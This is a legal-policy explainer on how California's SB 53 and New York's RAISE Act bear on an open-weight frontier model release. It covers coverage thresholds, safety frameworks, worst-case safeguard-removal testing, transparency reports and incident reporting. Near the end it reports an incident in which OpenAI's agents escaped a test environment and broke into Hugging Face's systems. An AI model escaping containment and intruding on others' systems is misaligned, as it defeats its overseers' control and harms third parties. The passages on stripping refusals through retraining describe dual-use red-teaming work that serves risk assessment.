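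Some cloud companies also train their own frontier models. If one of them hosts Developer A's model, it is a frontier developer making a frontier model available to others, so the literal wording might again require a transparency report. This would be strange, because Developer A has to publish a report anyway, and a large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its own framework, which has to cover only its own frontier models. The more sensible interpretation is that a model is no longer "new" once its developer has released it, so a host that does not change the weights does not have to publish a report. This argument would be weaker if the company fine-tuned the model before offering it.

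### Counting revenue

The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. A small laboratory owned by a large group therefore has to count the group's revenue. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, and neither law defines "control".

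All gross revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. An open-weight developer may earn little from a model it gives away, but if it funds its AI research by selling phones or advertising, that income counts too. The definition does not limit revenue to what is earned in the United States.

A company's status can change each January. Developer A had $2 billion in revenue in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer throughout 2027, including on the day it releases the weights. If its revenue had been $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, it would have become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

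In September 2025, legislators raised SB 53's threshold for developer revenue from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At the same time, they removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, which would otherwise have covered some of the open-weight models in the table.

### The link to each state

Developer A's worldwide release has the link to New York that the RAISE Act requires, even if the company has no office in the state and did all its training elsewhere.

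SB 53 has no equivalent clause and does not make doing business in California a condition of coverage, although Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) sensibly addresses its advice to companies that do business there and develop foundation models.

California courts generally presume that the legislature did not intend to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, and the US Constitution also limits how far a state can reach. A worldwide open release is not wholly outside California if people there download the weights. A foreign developer would have a better argument that SB 53 does not apply if it kept its model from Californians. Even if the law applies, either state might not be able to collect a penalty from a company with no American presence.

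SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. This exception could affect a model built for a federal agency, but such a contract is unlikely to conflict with publishing a report on a model that anyone can download.

Developer A therefore meets every part of the test in both states. It has the duties of a large frontier developer and must have its transparency report ready by 1 March 2027.

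### California's yearly review

These answers could change once California's Department of Technology reports on its yearly review of the definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing.

The California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, and it may publish them with the senders' names. Under the law, the department must consider whether developers can work out before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with any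 federal definition as far as that suits the law's purposes.

An alternative threshold comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. If California used that threshold, Grok 2 would exceed it. Most of the other models in the table would still fall below it, although GLM-5 would be close enough that counting reinforcement learning could push it over.

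A fixed threshold may also cover more companies over time because, as Orrick points out, cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over it. But training is also becoming more efficient, so a future model might be dangerous while staying below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department might recommend criteria based on what models can do.

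Capability criteria would make it harder for developers to know whether a model is covered, because nobody can be sure before training what it will be able to do. They might suit open-weight models better in one respect, since outsiders can test a downloaded model but often cannot check how much computing power was used to train it. The department could also recommend clearer wording on fine-tuners or bring back a rule on distillation.

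Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the final version leaves any change to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, still counts the choice of which companies to cover among the important early decisions.

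In November 2026, California published a separate set of AI recommendations that is easy to confuse with the review. It is *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor's office promoted the report on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

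That report proposes new duties, including mandatory safety standards and independent testing. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it also proposes requiring developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. An open-weight developer could not shut down copies it does not control, which was the objection to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. These proposals need legislation too, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

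Developer A can reasonably plan its March release around the current definitions. A California bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure. A change in California would not change New York's law, to which DIGIT can recommend amendments in its annual reports from 2028. Until New York's legislature also changed its definition, a model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

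## Writing a safety framework for models that will be released openly

As a large frontier developer, Developer A must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. It has this duty because of its size, whether or not it releases anything, so it needs a framework by 1 January 2027 at the latest, two months before it publishes the weights. Under both laws, the framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe ten matters:

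1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
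7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry all this out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models.

Open release makes little difference to standards and internal governance, but it changes what a developer can truthfully write about most of the rest.

### Promises the developer must keep

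Neither law sets a safety standard, so each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds and decides what to do when a model exceeds a threshold. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 called this a "very light-touch approach". Both legislatures found that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but neither made due care a legal duty.

A developer must comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. The laws excuse a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but they contain no similar excuse for breaking the framework, even if a promise turns out to be impossible to keep.

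New York's wording is stricter. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the framework "describes" how the developer "approaches" each matter, while in the New York State Senate's print it "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The sentence "We consider the risk of modification before release" might pass as a description of an approach. A developer describing in detail how it handles that risk would presumably have to explain which modifications it tests and what result would stop a release. A company subject to both laws should write one framework that meets New York's wording.

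A more detailed framework also gives the developer more promises to keep. Suppose Developer A already sells a closed model through an API and copies this sentence from its old framework into the one for its new open-weight model: "If we find that a deployed model exceeds our biological-risk threshold, we will suspend access until we have reduced the risk." It releases the new model's weights on 1 March 2027. In May, researchers show that the model exceeds the threshold when it has better tools than Developer A used in its tests. Developer A can switch off its API and delete its download page the same day, but it can't suspend access to copies people have already downloaded. It has broken its own framework, even though the model passed every test before release.

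The table shows how Developer A could rewrite this promise and others like it.

| Promise written for an API | What changes after release | Promise Developer A can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ban users who seek help with weapons | People running their own copies have no account | Ban them from Developer A's own service |
| Monitor use of the model | Developer A cannot see most use | Monitor its own service and regularly check popular modified versions on public sites |
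| Filter dangerous requests and answers | Users can leave the filters out | Publish filters with the weights, and assess the model without them |
| Withdraw or correct a dangerous model | Existing copies keep working | Stop distributing the weights, ask hosts to remove them, and publish a warning |
| Reassess the model after every major change | Other people change it without telling Developer A | Reassess after its own changes, and test likely modifications before release |

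Many open-weight developers also run their models as a service, so their frameworks can still include account bans and monitoring if they state that these measures apply only to that service. Without that statement, a claim to monitor the model for misuse could mislead readers about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must take further action, such as adding safeguards or stopping a release. The statutes allow several tiers of thresholds but do not say whether to measure the model as released or as other people might alter it. However, they refer to whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to do so still has the capability, so testing only the refusing version would produce a weak assessment.

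In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI recommend lower thresholds for open models. They argue that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training. The danger extends beyond such groups, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

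Z.AI and Concordia do not quantify how much lower the thresholds should be. They recommend an overall judgement that also considers how well society could withstand the harm. This is sensible risk management, but it makes compliance hard to check because almost any release could be consistent with an overall judgement. A developer could make its framework easier to check by naming a test score that triggers a formal review and promising to record the reasons for the decision.

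Their framework also leaves out loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A developer that uses the framework as a template must add loss of control, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

### Testing the worst case: the gpt-oss study

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what the model could do after others modified it. The model is below the laws' compute threshold, but the study is a useful example for developers of larger models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that developers had usually estimated the harm from an open release by checking how often the model refused unsafe requests. That method tests only the published version, which a determined attacker would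 modify.

The OpenAI team therefore modified the model as an attacker might. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Where possible, they also compared the models with human experts.

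Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the further training improved its scores on many tests, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point. It was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

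The cybersecurity training made little difference. The retrained model still scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release the original model.

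The study has several limits. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. They did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some results were too noisy to separate the models. They did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

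Small differences between models can also depend on which version was tested. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge, while the retrained version in the OpenAI study scored a point above o3. If a developer set its threshold at o3's score, these two results would fall on opposite sides of it, so the developer should allow for a margin of error.

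More recent work proposes broader tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model from that period whose developer had reported testing it this way before release. They add that people can alter a model by merging it with another, deleting parts of it or compressing it, and that researchers have rarely tested whether safeguards survive these changes. Developers have no standard set of attacks to test against, and trying every combination would cost too much.

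In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia called worst-case testing a necessary step before an open release. They also recommend that developers repeat the tests after any material change in training, tools or method of release, and state plainly that estimates for open models are less certain. But they suggest lighter testing for models well behind the best closed ones. That could become a weakness as closed models improve, because an open model that could help someone kill 50 people might then qualify for lighter testing.

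### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI relied partly on the marginal-risk argument: if people can already download a similar model, another release adds little danger, and withholding it would lose the benefits of openness without stopping an attacker. The argument is reasonable for a single release. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to its own.

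The argument becomes a problem when every developer uses it. If the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous biological skills, and each developer allows itself to exceed the current best by 4 points, the best score reaches 60 after five releases, although no single release made a large difference. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

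The laws give little support to the marginal-risk argument. They exclude risks from publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so its availability from other open models doesn't count. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack by itself.

A developer might instead rely on the words "materially contribute" in the definition of catastrophic risk. It could argue that an attacker without its model would have used another, so releasing the model contributed nothing. Neither law defines the phrase or clearly rules out this argument.

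The better reading is that "materially" refers to how much the model helped. This reading would exclude a model that only corrected the spelling in an attacker's notes, but not one that solved the hardest step, even if a rival model could have solved it too. Otherwise a developer could escape the definition by pointing to other foundation models, and the limit in the exclusion would have very little effect.

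Developer A should therefore assess the full risk in its framework and add the marginal risk as a separate figure. It may still give low marginal risk as a reason to release, because the laws leave that decision to the developer. But it should not treat a risk as absent just because other open models pose it too.

### Mitigations that last

Most of the mitigations an open-weight developer can fully promise are ones it completes before release, such as filtering the training data and training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a Meta model built to run on users' devices, describes safety training and a lightweight safety mechanism that operates while the model runs. Only the safety training is certain to be present in a downloaded copy, because it is built into the weights, and it lasts only until someone retrains the model.

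A framework should not present safety training as a barrier to determined attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resisted thousands of steps of further training, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many. Filtering the training data has a different weakness, because a model that never learned about a pathogen may still answer questions about it if the user supplies a scientific paper. A developer can promise to filter its data and report how well this worked in tests, but it can't promise that nobody will get dangerous help.

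*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research showing that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes. A developer can promise to publish instructions for these users and tools to check the fine-tuned model. OpenAI warned businesses using gpt-oss that they might need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products.

### Deciding to release the weights

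For an open release, the review before deployment is the developer's last chance to keep the model from the public. If Developer A first approves its model for an API, it should review the model again before publishing the weights, because the earlier approval will have relied on filters, monitoring and account bans.

A developer can delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible, by releasing the model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also commits the company to staged releases and to supporting the people who defend against misuse.

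Releasing a model first through an ordinary API reveals little about how retrained copies will behave, because customers cannot retrain it. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own computers would provide better evidence. In its framework, Developer A could promise to run such a service for a set period and name the findings that would stop it from moving to the next stage. Offering the service to customers would itself count as deployment.

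### Outside assessors

Neither law requires outside assessment, so a developer that uses none could probably comply in California by saying so. That might also be enough in New York, although the developer would have little to describe in detail.

For an open release, outside assessors need to finish early enough for the developer to act on their advice. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its worst-case tests. They received a draft of the paper on the tests and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. The review covered OpenAI's methods and was much less than a full audit, but it led to new tests before the release.

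After release, anyone can examine the model without the developer's permission, which is an advantage of openness. The developer can promise to receive and answer outsiders' findings, and can use them to improve its next model, but it can't make people replace the copies they already have.

### Unreleased weights

The duty to describe cybersecurity covers only "unreleased model weights", so Developer A does not have to explain how it will protect the weights after it releases them on 1 March. It does have to explain how it will protect them until then. If someone stole the weights in February, Developer A could no longer decide whether to release them, and it might not have finished its tests.

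Developer A will still have unreleased weights to protect after the release. They may include earlier versions of the model, a larger model it used for distillation, and any model it offers only through an API. The most sensitive may be the versions it deliberately made dangerous for worst-case testing. OpenAI did not release the versions it made from gpt-oss for this purpose. If Developer A gives testing partners copies of the weights before the release, the framework should explain how the partners must store them.

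A developer can't prevent people from altering public copies of its model, but it can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the official file, so that people who download the model can tell whether someone has changed their copy. Neither law requires this.

### Incidents and internal use

The framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An open-weight developer will often have to rely on others to report incidents. It can promise a staffed address for reports, a deadline for examining them and a list of hosts to alert, but it should not promise to detect every incident.

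Internal use is different because the developer controls the computers. Even after an open release, Developer A can realistically promise to log what its staff and its AI agents do with its own copy of a model, limit what that copy can reach, and shut it down. These controls matter whether or not a company releases its models openly, because it may use newer models internally, or versions without safeguards. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

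By default, large developers must send each state a summary of internal-use risk every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform OES in writing, but in New York DIGIT must agree to it. Neither law sets a length for the summaries or a frequency for the assessments behind them. A developer with no new assessment seems to have nothing to summarise, although it would need to check that this was consistent with what it promised in its framework about internal use.

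When another company downloads Developer A's model and runs it in its own offices, that isn't Developer A's internal use, and Developer A does not have to report on it.

### Updating the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Neither law prevents a developer from weakening its framework.

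This timing could cause a problem for open releases. Developer A could raise its biological-risk threshold on 20 February 2027, release a model on 1 March that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish the change as late as 22 March. If critics then persuaded it that the change was a mistake, it could not take the weights back. Arguably, the published framework remains binding until the developer replaces it, so the release would be a breach, but the text does not settle the point. Developer A can avoid the dispute by publishing any change before it releases a model that relies on it.

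The framework may also have to cover models that are already public. Both laws require it to apply to the developer's "frontier models" and make no exception for earlier releases. The developer can no longer apply most of the ten matters to such a model, but it can still respond to incidents and decide whether to keep offering the official download. An old model can also become more dangerous as people find better ways to retrain it or connect it to new tools.

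A stricter threshold can therefore cause an unexpected breach. Suppose Developer A makes a general promise that none of its models above the threshold will be available to the public. If it lowers the threshold in 2028 and its 2027 model exceeds the new one, it will already have broken that promise. Developer A should instead promise to apply the current threshold to new releases, use each annual review to reassess the older models it still distributes, and stop distributing any that fail.

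## The transparency report due when weights are released

Both laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. The report covers that particular release, whereas a large developer's framework covers all its frontier models. Posting weights counts as deployment, so Developer A's report must be on its website by the time the first outsider can download the weights on 1 March 2027.

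There is no grace period, so if Developer A opens the download page at 9 a.m. and publishes the report at 5 p.m., the report is late. A gap of a few minutes would hardly matter, but a note promising a later report does not meet the deadline. Developer A should publish the report before it opens the download page, because it could not recall copies that people downloaded before the report was out.

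The report must appear "clearly and conspicuously" on the developer's website. Neither law defines those words. Links to it from the announcement and the download page would probably be enough, but a file that readers can find only if they already know its address would not.

### What every frontier developer must publish

The two laws require identical transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, so one document can serve both states. That guide lists only four of the seven basic items, so it is safer to work from the statutes, which require all seven: the developer's website, a way for a person to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

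The contact matters more for an open release because people who run their own copies have no account or support line with the developer. A form or email address would be enough if someone reads the messages. A discussion page on a hosting site might also qualify, but it may require an account, and its messages are public, so it is a poor place to report a dangerous flaw. The laws do not specify how long the contact must work. Copies may circulate for years, so the address should not depend on one employee.

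If the API and the weights become available on different days, the report should give both dates. "Languages supported" presumably means the languages the developer designed the model to handle, since a large model can produce some text in many others. The output item covers only what the model produces, so the report can list text alone for a model that accepts images but outputs only text.

The restrictions and conditions are mainly in the licence and the acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids. The report should summarise both and link to them. A permissive licence may forbid no uses but still impose conditions, such as keeping a copyright notice. Terms that Developer A negotiates with one customer are not "generally applicable", so it can leave them out. If its API has stricter terms than its weights, it should describe the two sets of terms separately.

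### What a large developer must add

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

An analysis for the California Assembly described the report for developers below $500 million in annual revenue as "less stringent". The difference is that their reports don't have to include these summaries. Some guides don't make this clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* lists the summaries as a required part of transparency reports, without limiting the requirement to large developers.

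Neither law sets a length or level of detail for the summary. For open weights, the most useful fact is which version of the model the developer tested. A statement such as "The model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests" describes only the model as published. A reader also needs to know whether the developer tested a version retrained to stop refusing, what tools that version had, and how the result compared with the threshold in the framework.

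The summaries cover assessments carried out under the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can publish a thin report and still comply. If the framework did not call for tests on a retrained model, the laws do not clearly require the report to mention that gap. The report must still address outside evaluators, and it should say "none" if there were none. The last summary could cover the review that approved open release, any staged preview and the filtering of training data.

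AGORA's copy of SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum. The RAISE Act has no such sentence, although DIGIT can add publication requirements by rule.

### Using a model card

Both laws allow a developer to include the required information in a larger document instead of publishing a separate transparency report. Examples are a model card, which describes a model and its uses, and a system card, which usually also covers safety tests and safeguards.

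A typical model card on a hosting site is written for people who want to run the model. It is likely to include the licence, languages, sample code and general benchmark scores. It may well fall short of the statutory list by lacking a clear release date and a way to contact the developer without an account. A large developer's card would also need all four summaries, which general benchmark scores cannot replace.

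The basic duty is to publish the report on the developer's own website, but the clause on model cards does not repeat this requirement. A developer could argue that a complete card on Hugging Face is enough. The more natural interpretation is that the clause relaxes only the format, so the card must still appear on the developer's website. Developer A can avoid the question by posting the same card on its own site.

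Deciding which releases need a report is harder. Neither Morrison Foerster's guide nor Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to SB 53 discusses the cases below, and the New York guidance that the National Law Review describes concerns registration and filing deadlines. The answers below are inferences from the statutes unless a source is named.

### Weights that were public before the laws took effect

A developer very probably does not have to publish a report under either law for a model it released before that law took effect. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a developer cannot meet a deadline that passed before the law existed. Weights released in June 2025 therefore need no report in either state, while those released in June 2026 needed one under SB 53 but not under the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force.

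Continuing to offer a model for download probably does not trigger a report, even though the developer is arguably still making the model available. The deadline is tied to a "new" model, and counting continued downloads would make the report due continuously. Moving old weights to a second hosting site should not trigger a report either.

California's legislators also knew how to write a law that covers older systems. The summary at the head of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, describes an existing state law on disclosing training data that expressly covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022, but SB 53 itself has no similar date.

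The exemption ends if the developer substantially modifies the old model. For example, a developer that trains a 2025 model further and releases the result in 2027 must publish a report on the new version.

### An API first and the weights later

Suppose instead that Developer A had offered the same model through an API since 1 October 2026, published a report that day, and changed nothing before posting the weights on 1 March. Posting the weights is a deployment because outsiders can now copy the model. But read literally, neither law requires a second report, because the model is not new in the ordinary sense and Developer A has not modified it.

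The other side has two arguments. First, neither law defines "new", and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the public about risk. Second, the laws define an AI model as a "system" that generates outputs. If that system includes the filters around an API, the bare weights could be a substantially modified version of it.

The second argument is clever but strained. Both laws treat weights as parameters "in" a model and measure the model by the computing power used to train it, which suggests that separate filters are not part of it. The literal reading is therefore stronger. Unfortunately, it means the public would get no new account of the risks when the developer gives up control. If the API had opened before 2026, there might never be a report.

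Developer A should publish an updated report anyway. The October version might list only the API's terms and present monitoring and account bans as the main protections. If it remained the only report on the model after 1 March, it could mislead people about how Developer A manages the risk from downloaded copies. Developer A's review before the open release should also have given it something new to report.

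### Previews and leaks

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to identify every use that may count as deployment. For an open release, that includes access before launch day. If Developer A sends the weights to a testing laboratory on 1 February, no report is due because the exception for evaluation applies. But if it lets a bank use the model in the bank's business from 1 February, the report is due that day, even though the public release is a month later.

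The exception is less certain to cover cloud companies that prepare to offer the model from launch day. Developer A might send them the weights on 15 February so that they can adapt their software. Their main purpose in receiving a copy is to distribute the model, not to develop or evaluate it. Developer A could limit them by contract to testing until 1 March, which would help it rely on the exception. Publishing the report by 15 February would be safer but would announce the model early.

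If a thief posts the weights on 20 February, Developer A has not deployed the model, so the leak does not by itself make the report due. The official release on 1 March still requires the report because it is Developer A's first deployment of the model. If the company releases the weights early in response to the leak, it must also publish the report earlier.

If an employee makes the download page public by mistake, the company itself has made the model available, and the definition of "deploy" does not mention intent. Developer A should finish the report before it uploads the weights anywhere outsiders could reach them, including a page that is private for now.

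### New checkpoints, compressed versions and fine-tunes

Developers often publish several versions of a model, such as checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and quantised versions (compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware). Each needs a report if it is a "substantially modified version", which neither law defines. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 also leaves unclear what counts as a "material modification" of a framework.

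California's training-data law, AB 2013, is more specific than SB 53 about what counts as a substantial modification. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, the law includes new versions, new releases and other material changes to a system's function or performance. That definition does not settle what SB 53 means, but it shows that legislators could have covered every new version and did not write that into SB 53.

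Large developers must instead explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. Suppose Developer A's framework counts a change as substantial if further training uses more than 5 percent of the original computing power, or if the model's score on a biological-risk test rises by 3 points or more. In June it releases a checkpoint that took another 3 × 10^24 operations to train. That is 2 percent of the original 1.5 × 10^26, which is below the computing threshold, but the score has risen by 6 points, so a new report is due.

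Smaller frontier developers have no such framework. A sensible test for them is whether the change would make anything in the old report wrong, for example because the model can now produce images.

An ordinary quantised version probably does not need its own report, since it is meant to behave like the original, but the developer should test whether its abilities and safeguards are the same. The easiest solution is a single report that names every version released that day, including any base model (the version from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests). If Developer A waited until May to release the base model, it could not safely rely on a March report that covered only the chatbot.

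When a stranger fine-tunes the weights and posts the result, Developer A owes no report, because it has not deployed that version. The stranger usually owes none either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. The National Law Review, however, says that fine-tuning needs closer assessment. If Developer A releases the stranger's version under its own name, it owes a report, because that release is its own deployment.

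### Redactions

A developer may redact a report only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Compliance with foreign law is not a permitted ground, which could matter to developers based abroad.

Releasing the weights weakens some trade-secret claims. Developer A could hardly call its parameter count a trade secret when anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded file, though its training data and methods may still be secret. Public safety is a better reason to withhold the exact method its testers used to remove the safeguards, because a reader could apply it to the published weights the same day.

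The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows. "We have removed the names of two pathogens to protect public safety" would be enough. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The laws don't specify when that period starts. If it starts at publication, Developer A should keep the information until at least 1 March 2032.

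Because the laws require only summaries, a developer can leave out a detail without redacting it, and then doesn't have to disclose the omission.

### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban also applies outside the report, so it would cover a launch post, an interview or a reply on social media.

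It is risky to write "our acceptable-use policy prevents people from using the model to make weapons", because a policy forbids misuse but doesn't prevent it. "The model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" would be misleading if Developer A had tested only the version that refuses such requests. A smaller developer doesn't have to discuss catastrophic risk in its report, but if it does, the same ban on misleading statements applies.

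The exception applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes the model is harmless but never asked for the test results might meet only the first condition. If Developer A ran careful tests and outsiders found a new danger in May, its March statement could still have been reasonable. Neither law expressly requires Developer A to update the report when new evidence appears but the model has not changed. Repeating the March claim in June would be much harder to defend, so the company should add a dated correction.

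The National Law Review recommends keeping the evaluations, approvals and other evidence that supports public statements. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) similarly advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI match their documented practices. An open-weight developer has a further reason to do so, because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat some of its tests.

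### Developer A's release-day checklist

The entries below show what Developer A might publish or check. The test scores and other details are invented.

| Item | Developer A's entry for 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Timing | Report online at 8 a.m.; download page opens at 9 a.m. |
| Website | Company website, with the report linked from the announcement and the download page |
| Contact | Form and email address, open to anyone and checked daily |
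| Release date | 1 March 2027 for both the weights and the API |
| Languages | English, Spanish, French and Chinese |
| Output | Text, including computer code |
| Intended uses | General assistance, programming, and fine-tuning for specialist work |
| Restrictions or conditions | Commercial use allowed; copyright notice required; weapons development and cyberattacks forbidden; separate terms for the API |
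| Risk assessments | Tests for help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and evasion of control, on the published model and on versions retrained to remove refusals |
| Results | Highest biology score 34, against a release limit of 40; no other result above its limit; margins of error given |
| Outside evaluators | One laboratory repeated the biology tests over two weeks; no outsider checked the other tests |
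| Other framework steps | Training data filtered; safety committee approved open release separately on 22 February |
| Versions covered | Base model, chatbot and quantised chatbot |
| Redactions | Pathogen names and retraining recipe, withheld for public safety; full text kept until at least 1 March 2032 |
| Statements | Safety and legal staff have checked the report and the launch post against the test records |

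A smaller frontier developer could leave out the four rows from risk assessments to other framework steps.

### Checking a report from outside

Comparing the date the weights became public with the date the report did shows whether the report was late. Hosting sites often show when a developer uploaded each file, and web archives may hold dated copies of the report. An upload date alone is weak evidence, because the developer may have kept the page private at first. A public announcement with a working download link, on a day when the developer's site had no report, is much stronger evidence.

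An incomplete report is easier to spot because a reader can check it against the first column of the table. Missing risk summaries can be a breach only if the model is a frontier model and the company is a large frontier developer.

A report can also have a safety section that does not address catastrophic risk. The section may discuss only offensive language or bias, or state that the developer "followed its framework" without giving a result. It may give refusal rates without saying whether anyone tested the model with its refusals removed. The most telling comparison is between the report and the developer's framework. If Developer A commits in its framework to testing a retrained version before every open release and the report does not mention such a test, either the summary is incomplete or the company did not run the test.

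## Reporting critical safety incidents once the weights are public

Developer A's transparency report describes what the company knew on release day. If a downloaded copy later contributes to someone being hurt, the company may also have to file an incident report with each state. Every frontier developer has this duty, whatever its revenue, and neither law sets an end date for it. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", not just new ones, so a developer that owed no transparency report for an old release may still have to report an incident involving it.

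Harm outside California and New York, such as an injury in Ohio or Germany, could require a report. SB 53 does not specify where an incident must take place. New York's act has only one geographic requirement, a link between the model and the state, and a worldwide open release meets it.

A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm. Showing how to strip out the model's safeguards, or posting a version that answers any request, is not by itself an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said even this fell short of the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator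 who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

### Unauthorised access or modification

A critical safety incident occurs if someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies out) a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this results in death or bodily injury, even a minor injury to one person.

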